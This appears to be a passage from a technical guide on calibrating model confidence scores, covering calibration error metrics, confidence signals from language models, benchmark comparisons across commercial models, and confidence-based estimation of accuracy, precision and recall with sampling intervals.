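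Separate maps need enough cases for each class. If the clinic's reference data contained only ten "melanoma" answers, their observed accuracy would have a standard error of about 11 percentage points, and the map would mostly fit noise. To address this, Li and colleagues let classes with similar numbers of predictions share a temperature.

Another approach, built into scikit-learn, fits a yes/no map for each class against all the others. The probabilities may not add up to 1, so the software rescales them. If three classes come out at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the 0.6 becomes about 0.55, although 0.6 was the calibrated value. Berta and colleagues found this approach competitive when there were only a handful of classes but poor when there were many. On ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, every class-by-class map they tried except Platt scaling did worse than the raw scores, and plain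 temperature scaling beat them all. A map that let every class affect every other for 1,000 classes would need about a million fitted numbers.

### Measuring the error that remains

The most common measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error (ECE). Developers sort held-out cases into bins by confidence, take the gap between mean confidence and the share correct in each bin, and average the sizes of the gaps, weighted by the number of cases:

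ECE = Σ (n_m / n) × |mean confidence_m − share correct_m|

where n_m is the number of cases in bin m and n is the total. Here is an example with 1,000 cases and bins of equal width.

| Confidence | Cases | Mean confidence | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 50 | 0.55 | 0.60 | −0.05 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 50 | 0.65 | 0.60 | +0.05 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 100 | 0.75 | 0.70 | +0.05 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 200 | 0.85 | 0.80 | +0.05 |
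| 0.9–1.0 | 600 | 0.95 | 0.94 | +0.01 |

ECE = 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.026.

More than half the cases are in the top bin, where errors in opposite directions can cancel. The equal-sized version, often called adaptive calibration error, puts the same number of cases in every bin. With five bins of 200, the three lowest bins merge into one with a gap of 0.025, the next bin has a gap of 0.05, and the top bin splits into three. Suppose these three have mean confidences of 0.91, 0.95 and 0.99, and accuracies of 0.85, 0.97 and 1.00. The error is then 0.2 × (0.025 + 0.05 + 0.06 + 0.02 + 0.01) = 0.033. Kivimäki and colleagues used this version with 20 bins in their 2024 paper.

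Overconfidence in some bins and underconfidence in others can cancel out in a model's average confidence, but ECE counts both. Suppose a model has two bins of 500 cases each, one with confidence 0.9 and 80% correct (a gap of +0.1), the other with confidence 0.6 and 70% correct (a gap of −0.1). ECE is 0.1, but mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.75. Developers should therefore report the overall gap between mean confidence and accuracy as well as ECE. The overall gap is the error of the accuracy estimate on the cases at hand, and ECE indicates how large that error could become if the mix of cases changed. Kivimäki and colleagues found that the error of average confidence was in many cases strongly correlated with calibration error.

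ECE tends to be too high on small samples because it counts chance gaps between confidence and accuracy as miscalibration. In a bin of 13 cases with confidence 0.8, a perfectly calibrated model typically shows a gap of about nine percentage points. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, simulated a perfectly calibrated image classifier with 200 cases in 15 equal-width bins, and its ECE was consistently large. Using too few bins can make ECE too low, because gaps in opposite directions cancel within a bin. Roelofs and colleagues found that bins with equal numbers of cases gave less biased results and that the best number of bins grows with the sample. Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, later derived the number of bins that minimises their upper bound on the bias.

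This bias can lead developers to choose the wrong map. Roelofs and colleagues compared three maps on each of ten image models. The map with the lowest standard ECE was the best one for only three models. They also tested their own version of ECE, which uses the largest number of equal-sized bins for which accuracy still rises from each bin to the next. The map with the lowest score on this version was the best one for seven models. Developers can also draw artificial labels at random from the stated probabilities many times and compute ECE for each draw. If the real ECE falls within the range of these results, the data give no evidence of miscalibration.

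Another drawback of using ECE to choose between maps is that it does not penalise a map for erasing the differences in confidence between easy and hard cases. If 80% of the reference answers were correct, a map that gave every answer a confidence of 0.8 would have an ECE close to zero, but average confidence would stay at 0.8 whatever cases arrived later. The Brier score does penalise this loss. A map applied to a fixed model cannot improve how well the model separates the cases, so, as Berta and colleagues argue, any improvement in the Brier score must come from better calibration. When two different models are compared, a lower Brier score may only mean that one of them separates the cases better.

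Some monitoring software relies on ECE anyway. The function in *Source code for nannyml.calibration*, by Nuyttens and Bialek, fits an isotonic map to 90% of the reference data and applies it to the other 10%, repeating this for ten random splits. It then pools the held-out predictions, computes ECE over ten equal-sized bins, and recommends calibration only if ECE has fallen. This helps avoid an unnecessary map, but Berta and colleagues found that maps built from steps or bins look better by ECE than by Brier score. Developers who try several maps and keep the best one also need a final set of unused labelled cases to evaluate it, because the best score is partly luck.

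### Looking for groups with the wrong confidence

Even a map that passes these checks can be wrong for particular groups. In the bank example, the classifier's answers for salaried and self-employed applicants all had confidence 0.8, but 90% were correct for one group and 70% for the other. Developers can check the groups they think of, but they may miss some for which the map is wrong. *When does a predictor know its own loss?* (Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025) shows how a second model can search for such groups.

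Let p be the stated probability of an outcome and y the actual outcome, 1 or 0. The squared loss is (y − p)². If p is right, the loss will be (1 − p)² with probability p and p² with probability 1 − p, which averages p(1 − p). This is the model's own estimate of its loss, which Gollakota and colleagues call self-entropy. The actual loss differs from it by

(y − p)² − p(1 − p) = (y − p)(1 − 2p)

If p is calibrated for every kind of input, y − p averages zero for each kind, and no forecast of the loss is better than p(1 − p). A second model can forecast the loss better only by finding inputs where y − p does not average zero, which are inputs where the first model is miscalibrated.

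Gollakota and colleagues prove this in both directions. The second model's advantage is the mean squared error of p(1 − p) as a forecast of the loss, minus the mean squared error of the second model's forecast. Miscalibration is the average of (y − p) × c, where c is a weight between −1 and 1 that depends on the input and on p. A model is called multicalibrated if this average is near zero for every weight in a rich collection. If the second model has an advantage of α, some weight gives a miscalibration of at least α/2. Conversely, if a weight that includes the factor (1 − 2p) gives a miscalibration of β, one can build a second model with an advantage of at least β².

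For the bank, let y be 1 if an answer is correct, so p = 0.8 and the model always estimates its loss as 0.16. The actual average loss is 0.10 for the salaried and 0.22 for the self-employed. A second model that learned this difference from employment status would have an advantage of 0.06² = 0.0036, which is small even though the confidence is wrong by ten percentage points for everyone. The advantage would be about four standard errors above zero on 1,000 held-out cases but only 1.3 on 100, so the test needs a fair number of labels.

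As a test before deployment, it works as follows:

1. Take labelled cases that played no part in training the model or fitting the map, and calculate the squared loss for each.
2. On some of these cases, train a regression model to predict the loss from the inputs and the calibrated probability.
3. On the remaining cases, compare its mean squared error with that of p(1 − p).
4. If the second model does better by more than chance would explain, find the cases where its forecasts differ most from p(1 − p). Correct the confidence for those groups, or retrain the model, and repeat the test on new cases.

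Gollakota and colleagues tested the idea on two public banking datasets, one on credit-card defaults and one on a marketing campaign. They combined six kinds of base model with four kinds of loss predictor and measured calibration error in groups of people defined by features such as occupation, education and gender, with 13 groups in one dataset and 15 in the other. The loss predictor's advantage was greater when the base model was worse calibrated in its worst group. With a neural network as the loss predictor, the advantage was also greater within the worse-calibrated groups when the base model was a decision tree, support vector machine or naive Bayes. It was negligible for logistic regression, random forests and neural networks, which were well calibrated overall. The paper had listed decision trees among the models that usually need no correction, so even experienced researchers can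 be wrong about which models to check.

These experiments show that the advantage tracks miscalibration in groups the researchers had already defined, but they don't show how often the test finds groups that nobody suspected. If the test finds no advantage, that rules out only the patterns that the second model could learn from its inputs. More inputs make the test stronger. For example, a hospital that buys a model for reading X-rays could give the second model the patient's history, which the developer may never have had.

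The test cannot detect errors in scores of p = 1/2. The squared loss there is 1/4 whether the outcome is 1 or 0, so the model's own estimate of its loss is exactly right. If a model scored every case 0.5 and every case turned out to be positive, its scores would be badly wrong, but no second model could estimate its loss any better. This happens because the factor 1 − 2p in the formula is zero at p = 1/2 and small nearby. Log loss has the same limitation.

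Gollakota and colleagues suggest using several losses with different blind spots. One could add 0.4y to the squared loss, which changes the model's own estimate of its loss to p(1 − p) + 0.4p and moves the blind spot to p = 0.7. At p = 0.5, the loss is then 0.65 for a positive case and 0.25 for a negative one, so the second model again has a difference to predict.

### Freezing the result

After the checks, the developers freeze the model, the software that prepares its inputs, the score and the map as a single version. If they retrain the model, they have to fit and check a new map, even if accuracy hasn't changed, because the retrained model may produce different scores for the same cases.

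Developers also have to set the rule that turns scores into decisions. A calibration map can move a score from 0.45 to 0.55, which changes a "no" to a "yes" if the software applies a threshold of 0.5 to the new score. Developers who want the map only for monitoring should base decisions on the raw score and use the calibrated score to estimate how often those decisions are right. The log should contain both scores and the version number, so that anyone who later finds a fault in the map can apply a corrected one to the old cases.

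## Obtaining usable confidence from a language model

A classifier gives each class on a fixed list a probability, so its confidence is easy to log. A language model writes its answer as text, and the same answer can be worded in many ways. None of the numbers it produces while writing is the probability that the answer is correct, so the operator has to choose a substitute. The substitutes differ in how much compute they need, what access to the model they require, and how reliable they remain when the questions change.

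### Many wordings, one answer

Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

| Answer | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Canberra" | 0.40 |
| "It's Canberra" | 0.25 |
| "The capital is Canberra" | 0.20 |
| "Sydney" | 0.15 |

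If a model answers a question with "Canberra", the logged probability of that exact wording might be 0.40, even though 85% of the model's answers would name Canberra. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Calibrated Decisions at Scale*, make the general point that token probabilities describe a model's choice of words, not its belief about the event. Adding up the probabilities of all the wordings that share a meaning gives 0.85, but this is only how often the model would give that answer, which may not match how often such answers are right.

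Longer answers also tend to have lower probabilities. An answer of ten tokens, each with probability 0.95, has a probability of only 0.60. Researchers therefore often average the logarithms of the token probabilities, so that long answers don't score low just for being long. Multiple-choice questions avoid most of these problems, because the model can answer with a single letter.

Someone also has to define "correct". Nguyen's *Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs* (2026) counted a trivia answer as correct if it contained the expected text, a rule that would accept "not Canberra" when the expected answer was "Canberra". For multiple-choice questions, software looked for the chosen letter, and another language model judged the answers where the software couldn't find it, which were 74% to 97% of answers, depending on the model. Two judge models disagreed on 13 of the 100 answers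 they both marked. That much disagreement can easily exceed the gap between confidence and accuracy that an operator wants to measure.

The definition of a correct answer can change the verdict on a model. Rafe and Das used TypeSafe's Jev to extract facts from police crash reports, such as whether drugs were involved. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, Jev scored 0.48 on drug involvement against the official crash database but 0.96 against people who had read the same reports. The scores differed because officers often described drug use in the text and left the database field empty.

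### Four sources of confidence

**Token probabilities** require no extra computation once the model has written its answer. Nguyen converted the average log-probability ℓ into a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1 / (1 + exp(−(2ℓ + 3))). The constants 2 and 3 determine that ℓ = −1.5 gives a score of 0.5, so that score does not mean that half of such answers are right. The main obstacle is getting access to token probabilities. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) used 19 language models through online services, and none returned usable token probabilities.

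**A stated percentage** works with any model, because the prompt just asks for one, and it uses only a few extra tokens. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) tested this method with two model families on 100 trivia questions. It measured AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is guessing. Stated confidence reached AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937. But rewording the request without changing its meaning moved the confidence scores for the same answers by 0.043 to 0.084 on average, and 4% to 9% of answers crossed a threshold of 0.8.

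A variant called P(True) prompts the model to answer yes or no to whether its answer is correct, and uses the probability of the token "Yes" as its confidence. This again requires token probabilities.

**Agreement among repeated samples** also works with any model. The operator asks the same question ten times, groups the answers by meaning, and records 0.7 if seven agree. This requires ten answers instead of one, and it can fail when the model repeats the same mistake. In Meyer and colleagues' test, three additional samples all agreed with four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight, and agreement reached an AUROC of only 0.765 and 0.790 for the two models.

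A **probe** is a small classifier that uses a model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while reading the question, to predict whether the model will answer correctly. Running a probe takes less computation than generating one token. A probe requires labelled questions for training and access to the model's internals, which companies rarely give.

| Source | Access needed | Extra cost per answer | Main weakness |
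|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Token probabilities | None | Depend on wording |
| Stated percentage | Any model | A few tokens | Changes with the prompt |
| P(True) | Token probabilities | One short call | Quality varies by model |
| Agreement among samples | Any model | Several full answers | Misses repeated mistakes |
| Probe | Internal activations | Less than one token | Needs labels for training |

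*On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared stated percentages, P(True) and probes on three open models and seven sets of questions. Probes were generally best for two of the models, and stated percentages for the third, gpt-oss-20b. Qwen3-8B's raw stated confidence had a mean squared error of 0.467 on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, compared with 0.311 for random numbers. An isotonic map fitted to labelled questions cut the error to 0.027. Much of that gain probably came from lowering the confidence to match the model's low accuracy on these questions, which is the correction an operator needs when averaging confidence to estimate accuracy.

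### One response or one question

A language model usually picks its tokens partly at random, so it may answer a question correctly on Monday and wrongly on Tuesday. Yang and colleagues therefore separate the probability that one particular response is correct from the model's expected success rate on the question:

μ = P(a newly sampled response to this question is correct)

They estimate μ by sampling 100 responses and counting the correct ones. If 60 are correct, a confidence of s = 0.6 describes the model's ability on this question perfectly. Yet anyone who checks it against a single response will find an error, because the response is either right (1) or wrong (0). The expected squared error splits into two parts:

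E[(s − correct)²] = (s − μ)² + μ(1 − μ)

With s = μ = 0.6, the first part is zero and the second is 0.24. The second part comes from the randomness of the model's output, so no estimate made before the model responds can remove it.

The distinction matters little for average accuracy. If the system gives each user one sampled response, its expected accuracy is the mean of μ over all questions, and a calibrated confidence in each response has the same mean. The distinction matters more when a system makes several attempts at each question. Suppose one model has μ = 0.6 on every question, and another is always right on 60% of questions and always wrong on the rest. Both are right 60% of the time on the first attempt. Given four attempts, the first model answers 97% of questions correctly at least once, while the second still answers only 60%.

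Yang and colleagues compared two ways of predicting whether at least one of 64 attempts by Qwen3-8B at a mathematics problem would succeed. Predicting from whether a single response was correct gave a mean squared error of 0.154. A probe trained to predict μ from the question alone gave an error of 0.013.

### What 15 models stated about their own answers

The stated percentage is often the only signal available. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, using 200 original four-choice questions that were kept private so that no model could have trained on them. The questions were split equally among spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, recall of particular words in well-known books, and facts the models had no way to find out, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

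The prompt asked for a letter and a whole number from 0 to 100, and explained that 25 meant a random guess. Each model answered every question three times. The researchers ranked the models by Brier score. Always guessing and stating 25% would score 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse than that. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Accuracy | Brier score | ECE |
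|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.086 |
| One human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.053 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.067 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.149 | 0.141 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.124 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.344 |

ffrench-Constant and colleagues call Claude Opus 4.6 the best-calibrated model, but the Brier score also rewards a model for separating easy questions from hard ones. By ECE, GPT-5 Standard was level with it, and the volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question, beat every model. With only 200 questions, small differences mean little in any case.

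The differences between models matter more to an operator. A batch's average confidence can differ from its accuracy by no more than the ECE, so on these questions the estimate was at most about seven points off for Opus 4.6 but could have been 34 points off for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Nearly all of Flash-Lite's confidence scores were either near 25% or between 80% and 100%, and it was badly overconfident about spatial reasoning and book passages.

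Some answers came with no usable confidence. GPT-5 Nano failed to give a valid answer 18.7% of the time, and many of the failures across models were refusals to quote copyrighted books. The researchers counted each failure as a random guess with 25% confidence, which is sensible for a benchmark. In a live log, the same rule would mix confidence values assigned by the operator with those reported by the model.

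### When the questions change

Reference questions seldom match live traffic exactly, so a confidence signal is useful only if it still works when the topic changes. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions in science, medicine and arithmetic before answering them, and tested them on whole topics left out of training. They defined accuracy on each question as the probability the model gave to the correct option. Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.04). Afterwards, a trained probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.73 with accuracy.

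The researchers then asked whether the trained confidence tracked accuracy or output consistency, which is the entropy score described earlier, applied to the answer options. Consistency is high whenever a model concentrates its probability on one option, right or wrong. If a model gives a wrong option a probability of 0.97 and each of the other three 0.01, its consistency is 0.88 and its accuracy is 0.01. A confidence that tracks consistency would be high here, even though the answer is almost certain to be wrong.

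On arithmetic, where the test topics closely resembled the training topics, confidence tracked accuracy. For Qwen3.5-9B, confidence had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. On medicine, where the test topics were new, the correlation was higher with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). When models trained on arithmetic answered science or medical questions, their confidence also tracked consistency more closely than accuracy. Across 38,581 test questions, the further a question was from the training data, the more closely confidence followed consistency.

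This seriously limits monitoring. If users start asking about a subject on which the model consistently gives the same wrong answers, its average confidence will stay high. In the medical example, confidence never fell below 25%, the level of a random guess, even though the model's accuracy was close to zero on many questions. The models in the study were small and answered without writing out their reasoning, so larger models that reason first may do better.

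Nguyen compared a classifier trained on 1,000 labelled questions with signals that need no labels. The classifier predicted from the question alone whether a model would answer correctly. Three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answered exam questions like the classifier's training data, and then trivia questions. The table gives the average AUROC.

| Signal | Exam questions | Trivia questions |
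|---|---|---|
| Average token log-probability | 0.681 | 0.782 |
| Model's yes/no self-assessment | 0.605 | 0.703 |
| Trained classifier | 0.662 | 0.546 |

The classifier had learned which kinds of exam question were hard, which was almost useless for trivia. Its performance levelled off after 250 to 500 examples, so more labels of the same kind did not help. Averaging all the label-free signals was no better than using log-probability alone, and for one model it lowered the AUROC from 0.714 to 0.523.

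Nguyen concludes that token probabilities transfer because they measure the model's output and not the mix of questions. That holds for ranking, which is all AUROC measures. Halving every confidence score would leave the AUROC unchanged but halve the average confidence, so a signal can rank new questions well and still give a badly wrong estimate of accuracy. Nguyen's classifier was also simple and did not use the model's answer or activations.

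Labels may help more when combined with other signals. Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem (2026), in *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models*, train a classifier on existing confidence scores and the model's record on the most similar labelled questions. They report better results than the original scores across several models and datasets. The classifier's inputs also include how similar those labelled questions are, so it could learn to give them less weight when they are a poor match, provided its training data include such cases.

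### Jev and the promise of calibrated decisions

Some companies now sell models that return decisions instead of text. The first commercial one was Jev, which TypeSafe released in September 2026. A user supplies text and a question with a fixed set of options, and Jev returns a probability for each option. Because each option is a single answer, its probability is not split among different wordings.

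In the launch announcement, *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, TypeSafe's founder Almeida (2026) promises that "all answers are accompanied with calibrated probabilities and confidence scores". A table in the announcement explains "calibrated" as "higher confidence means higher accuracy", but that describes ranking, which is a weaker property than calibration. If answers with confidence 0.9 were right 70% of the time and answers with confidence 0.6 were right 40% of the time, higher confidence would mean higher accuracy, but any accuracy estimate based on average confidence would be 20 points too high. Rafe and Das note that TypeSafe has published no calibration metrics.

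Molas objects that calibration depends on the user's data. Molas also cites a user's report that Jev gave a fair coin a 0.92 probability of landing heads, and an experiment in which two of Jev's question formats were calibrated differently on the same problem. TypeSafe cannot guarantee calibration on data it knows nothing about, so the objection is sound. But it does not show that Jev is miscalibrated for any particular user, who would need labels to find out.

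Ibrahim and Zaki ran an independent test with 7,977 items in 18 tasks, such as detecting emotion, stance or misinformation. They used three tasks as a pilot and registered their predictions in advance. On the other 15, Jev had a median ECE of 0.157. The stated percentages of 16 of the 19 language models had higher error, but those of three Claude models had lower error, with Opus 5 at 0.066. So a percentage stated by a strong general model can be better calibrated than the output of a model built for the purpose.

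Calibration differed widely between tasks, which the median does not show. Jev's ECE was 0.063 on Indian English dialect, the lowest of the 22 models on that task, but 0.538 on empathy in peer-support conversations. Jev gave 78% of the empathy items a confidence of at least 0.9 and got only 38% of those right. An operator who had checked Jev only on dialect would have had no warning of this overconfidence. The samples also contained a fixed share of each class, so even the good results may not carry over to traffic with a natural mix of classes.

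Rafe and Das found an error in the other direction. They compared Jev's answers to 16 yes/no questions about crash reports with 2,416 human judgements. The average positive-class score was 4.8%, but the correct answer was "yes" in only 2.7% of cases. An agency that added up the scores over 100,000 answers would therefore expect 4,800 positive cases instead of 2,700. The ECE was only 0.023, but that is a large error when positive cases are this rare.

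Part of this error comes from rounding. Jev returned scores in steps of 0.01 and never returned zero in 2.4 million answers. Its scores for 1,000 reports therefore add up to at least 10, even if the fact is true of only 2 of them. Platt scaling, fitted on half of the reports and tested on the other half, cut the ECE to 0.007. Fitting a separate map for each question helped for 10 of the 11 questions with enough positive cases to fit one, and made the eleventh slightly worse.

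A consultancy's test points to overconfidence on a different task. In *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages* (Islam, 2026), Jev sorted messages into 77 categories with 79.5% accuracy and an average confidence of 88.1%. In 6.2% of cases, it gave the correct category a probability of exactly zero, which changing the temperature cannot raise. This was one run on one public dataset, so the result is worth following up but does not establish an error rate for banks.

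*TypedBench* (2026), a benchmark for models of this type, found that the same model could be overconfident on one question and underconfident on another. It recommends correcting confidence separately for each question and answer format rather than once per model.

### Averaging over live traffic

An operator should treat a language model's raw confidence as a score to calibrate, whatever its source. The calibration maps described earlier work here too, provided the operator has marked a sample of real answers as right or wrong.

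As with any classifier, a single calibration map for all traffic can fail when the mix of questions changes, so an operator with enough labels should fit a separate map for each type of question.

Operators also need a rule for missing scores. In Ibrahim and Zaki's test, DeepSeek V3.2 declined to give a confidence for 55% of items. If an operator drops such items, the average confidence describes only the rest. Suppose 900 of 1,000 answers have well-calibrated confidences averaging 0.85, and the other 100 have no score and are right half the time. Overall accuracy is then 0.815, not 0.85. The operator should report the share of missing scores and use labels to estimate accuracy on those items separately.

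Many operators use confidence to decide which answers to accept automatically, but a threshold that looks safe on reference data often isn't. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of decision models, tested thresholds chosen so that the accepted reference answers just reached a target accuracy. In 147 of 190 evaluations, accuracy then fell below the target. A threshold that barely reaches the target on reference data has often done so by chance. The audit also found that text noisier than the reference data could lower accuracy by a few points and push it below the target, so the reference data should include the typing errors and fragments that real users send.

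When a task has several steps, calibrated confidence in each step is not enough to determine how often the whole task succeeds. Suppose an AI agent takes five steps, each with a calibrated confidence of 0.9, and the task succeeds only if all five are right. If errors are independent, 0.9⁵ ≈ 59% of tasks succeed. If the errors all fall in the same tasks, the figure is 90%, and if no two errors fall in the same task, it is 50%. An agent that notices and repairs its own mistakes could do better still.

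There is little direct evidence on multi-step tasks. *Jev-ToM* (2026), a study of how well decision models reason about other people's beliefs, mentions the JEVal benchmark, in which fast single decisions could accompany lower success on long tasks. ffrench-Constant and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to long texts or conversations. Until better studies exist, an operator who wants to estimate task success should record one confidence score for each finished task and calibrate the scores against whether the tasks succeeded.

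### New versions and new prompts

A calibration map is valid only for the model version, prompt and settings it was fitted on. Calibration can change between versions in ways that the change in accuracy doesn't predict. In *Confidence Bench*, accuracy rose from Claude Opus 4.1 to 4.5 while ECE went up slightly, from 0.124 to 0.141. From Opus 4.5 to 4.6, accuracy barely changed and ECE fell by half.

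An old calibration map can therefore make a better model look worse than it is. Suppose the old version was right on 80% of the answers it gave a confidence of 0.9, so the map turns 0.9 into 0.8. If the new version is right on 90% of such answers, the map still turns 0.9 into 0.8, and the operator's estimate for them is ten points too low. If the new version were instead more overconfident than the old one, the same map would make the estimate too high and hide the problem.

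Prompt wording matters as much. *TypedBench* found that rewording a rule changed its strongest model's accuracy by 24 points. Meyer and colleagues found that rewording prompts changed confidence even when the answers stayed the same. A change to the prompt can therefore alter the answers, the confidence in them, or both, so an average taken across the change combines results from two different systems.

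The remedy is to keep the labelled reference questions and rerun them after every change. If the answers come from fixed options, the old labels still apply and the check needs only computing time. If the model writes free text, someone has to mark the new answers. The operator then fits a new map and starts a new series of averages.

This works only if the operator knows that something has changed. Companies that host models can update them without changing their names, so the log should record the exact version that each call returns, as Ibrahim and Zaki did, along with the prompt and settings. If the provider doesn't report a version, the operator can send the same few questions every day and look for a lasting shift in the scores.

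## Estimating accuracy, precision, recall and cost from confidence

Once a model's scores are calibrated, an operator can estimate its performance on unlabelled cases mostly by adding up those scores. Average confidence (AC) estimates accuracy as the mean confidence over a batch, because the two are equal when confidence is calibrated on the deployment data. Confidence-based performance estimation (CBPE) extends the idea to the whole confusion matrix, which gives estimates of precision, recall, F1 and cost. An operator computes both over a monitoring window, a batch of consecutive deployment cases.

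### Adding up the scores

Take a window of ten cases with calibrated positive-class scores, where the model answers "yes" from a score of 0.5 upwards.

| Answer | Positive-class scores | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.95, 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 | 0.95, 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 |
| "No" | 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 0.95, 0.95 |

The ten confidences add up to 8.35, so AC is 0.835. An operator could instead count each answer with confidence above 0.5 as right, but all ten are above 0.5, so the estimate would be 100%. Elder, Arnold and colleagues (2021) found in *Learning Prediction Intervals for Model Performance* that averaging confidences gave better estimates than this kind of counting.

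CBPE uses the scores of the "yes" and "no" answers separately:

1. Add up the scores of the "yes" answers. The sum, 3.25, is the expected number of true positives.
2. Subtract it from the number of "yes" answers. The remaining 4 − 3.25 = 0.75 is the expected number of false positives.
3. Add up the scores of the "no" answers. The sum, 0.9, is the expected number of false negatives.
4. Subtract it from the number of "no" answers. The remaining 6 − 0.9 = 5.1 is the expected number of true negatives.

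If 95% of cases with a score of 0.95 are positive, a "yes" with that score adds 0.95 to the expected true positives and 0.05 to the expected false positives. The usual formulas then give the metrics:

- accuracy = (3.25 + 5.1) / 10 = 0.835, the same as AC
- precision = 3.25 / 4 ≈ 0.81
- recall = 3.25 / (3.25 + 0.9) ≈ 0.78
- F1 = 6.5 / (6.5 + 0.75 + 0.9) ≈ 0.80

Precision depends only on the scores of the "yes" answers, but recall also depends on the scores of the "no" answers, which include the missed positives. When positives are rare, a small error in the low scores can make the recall estimate badly wrong. Suppose a model answers "yes" to 100 cases, and 80 of those answers are correct. It gives another 10,000 cases a score of 0.01, although only 0.5% of them are positive. CBPE would estimate 100 misses instead of 50, and a recall of 0.44 instead of 0.62, because of a calibration error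 of half a percentage point.

The same sums apply to other kinds of decision. Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, use them on safety filters for language models, averaging an estimated chance of error separately over the items a filter passed and those it blocked. Kivimäki and colleagues (2024) apply them to a rule that accepts confident answers and refers the rest to a person. In the example, if the rule accepted the six answers with confidence of at least 0.85, it would let through an expected 0.45 errors and refer four answers, of which 2.8 would be correct on average. These figures describe the rule's performance, which Kivimäki and colleagues warn against confusing with the model's own accuracy.

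### How far the truth may lie from the estimate

The estimates are averages. The actual number of correct answers in the window is a whole number, so it will differ from the estimate of 8.35. If the scores are calibrated and the cases are independent, each answer is like a toss of a biased coin that lands on "correct" with probability equal to the answer's confidence. The number of correct answers then follows a Poisson binomial distribution. The binomial distribution is the special case in which every answer has the same confidence.

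To find the probability of exactly k correct answers, one lists every set A of k cases and adds up the probabilities that these cases are right and all the others wrong:

P(K = k) = Σ over A of [product of q_i for i in A] × [product of (1 − q_i) for i not in A]

where q_i is the confidence of case i. Ten answers can be right or wrong in 1,024 combinations. For 500 answers the list would be impossibly long, but an algorithm based on the fast Fourier transform gives the exact distribution almost instantly. For the ten cases, the result is as follows.

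| Correct answers | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 14.4% | 33.5% | 31.3% | 15.4% | 4.5% | 0.9% |

A 95% interval runs from 6 to 10 correct answers, because the range 7 to 10 has a probability of only 94.6%. The operator can conclude from ten cases only that accuracy in this window is probably between 0.6 and 1.

The variance of the number of correct answers is Σ q_i(1 − q_i), which is 1.21 for these ten scores, so the standard deviation of accuracy is √1.21 / 10, or 0.11. If a larger window repeats the same ten scores, the standard deviation is inversely proportional to the square root of the window size. The table gives approximate 95% intervals.

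| Cases in the window | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.60–1.00 | 0.50–1.00 | 0.50–1.00 |
| 100 | 0.76–0.90 | 0.70–0.93 | 0.69–0.89 |
| 1,000 | 0.81–0.86 | 0.78–0.85 | 0.75–0.81 |

The interval for precision comes from the distribution of true positives, divided by the fixed number of "yes" answers. Recall is harder to compute because both true positives and false negatives are uncertain. In their 2025 paper on CBPE, Kivimäki and colleagues go through every possible pair of the two counts, compute the recall for each pair, and weight it by the pair's probability. They handle F1 the same way.

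For the ten cases, the average of this distribution is 0.81, slightly higher than the recall of 0.78 calculated earlier by dividing the expected true positives by the expected positives. In simulations with many different sets of scores, the average gap between the two methods was below 0.001 by a window size of 100. Kivimäki and colleagues recommend the full distribution for small windows. For windows of about 500 or more, the simple division is enough if the operator doesn't need an interval.

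They also tested whether the intervals contain the true value as often as they should. They generated random scores and drew each label with the probability given by its score, so the scores were calibrated by construction. Over 10,000 trials at each window size from 100 to 1,000, the 90% and 95% intervals for all four metrics contained the true value about as often as intended, or slightly more often.

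*Calculating Sampling Error*, from the monitoring library NannyML, describes a different band, which extends three standard errors on either side of the estimate and is calculated from the reference data and the window size. For 1,000 cases at 83.5% accuracy, that is about 3.5 percentage points either way, compared with 2.2 for the Poisson binomial interval. The difference is partly due to the library's choice of three standard errors. But when Kivimäki and colleagues set both methods to 95% in 2024, NannyML's band was still far too wide. It also has the same width for every window of a given size, whether the model's answers are nearly certain or close to guesses.

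### What the intervals leave out

A Poisson binomial interval doesn't account for calibration error, because it assumes every score is exactly right. If confidence in the example were five points too high on average, true accuracy would be about 0.785. The interval for ten cases would still contain that figure, but the interval for 1,000 cases, 0.81 to 0.86, would not, because adding cases narrows the interval without correcting the bias.

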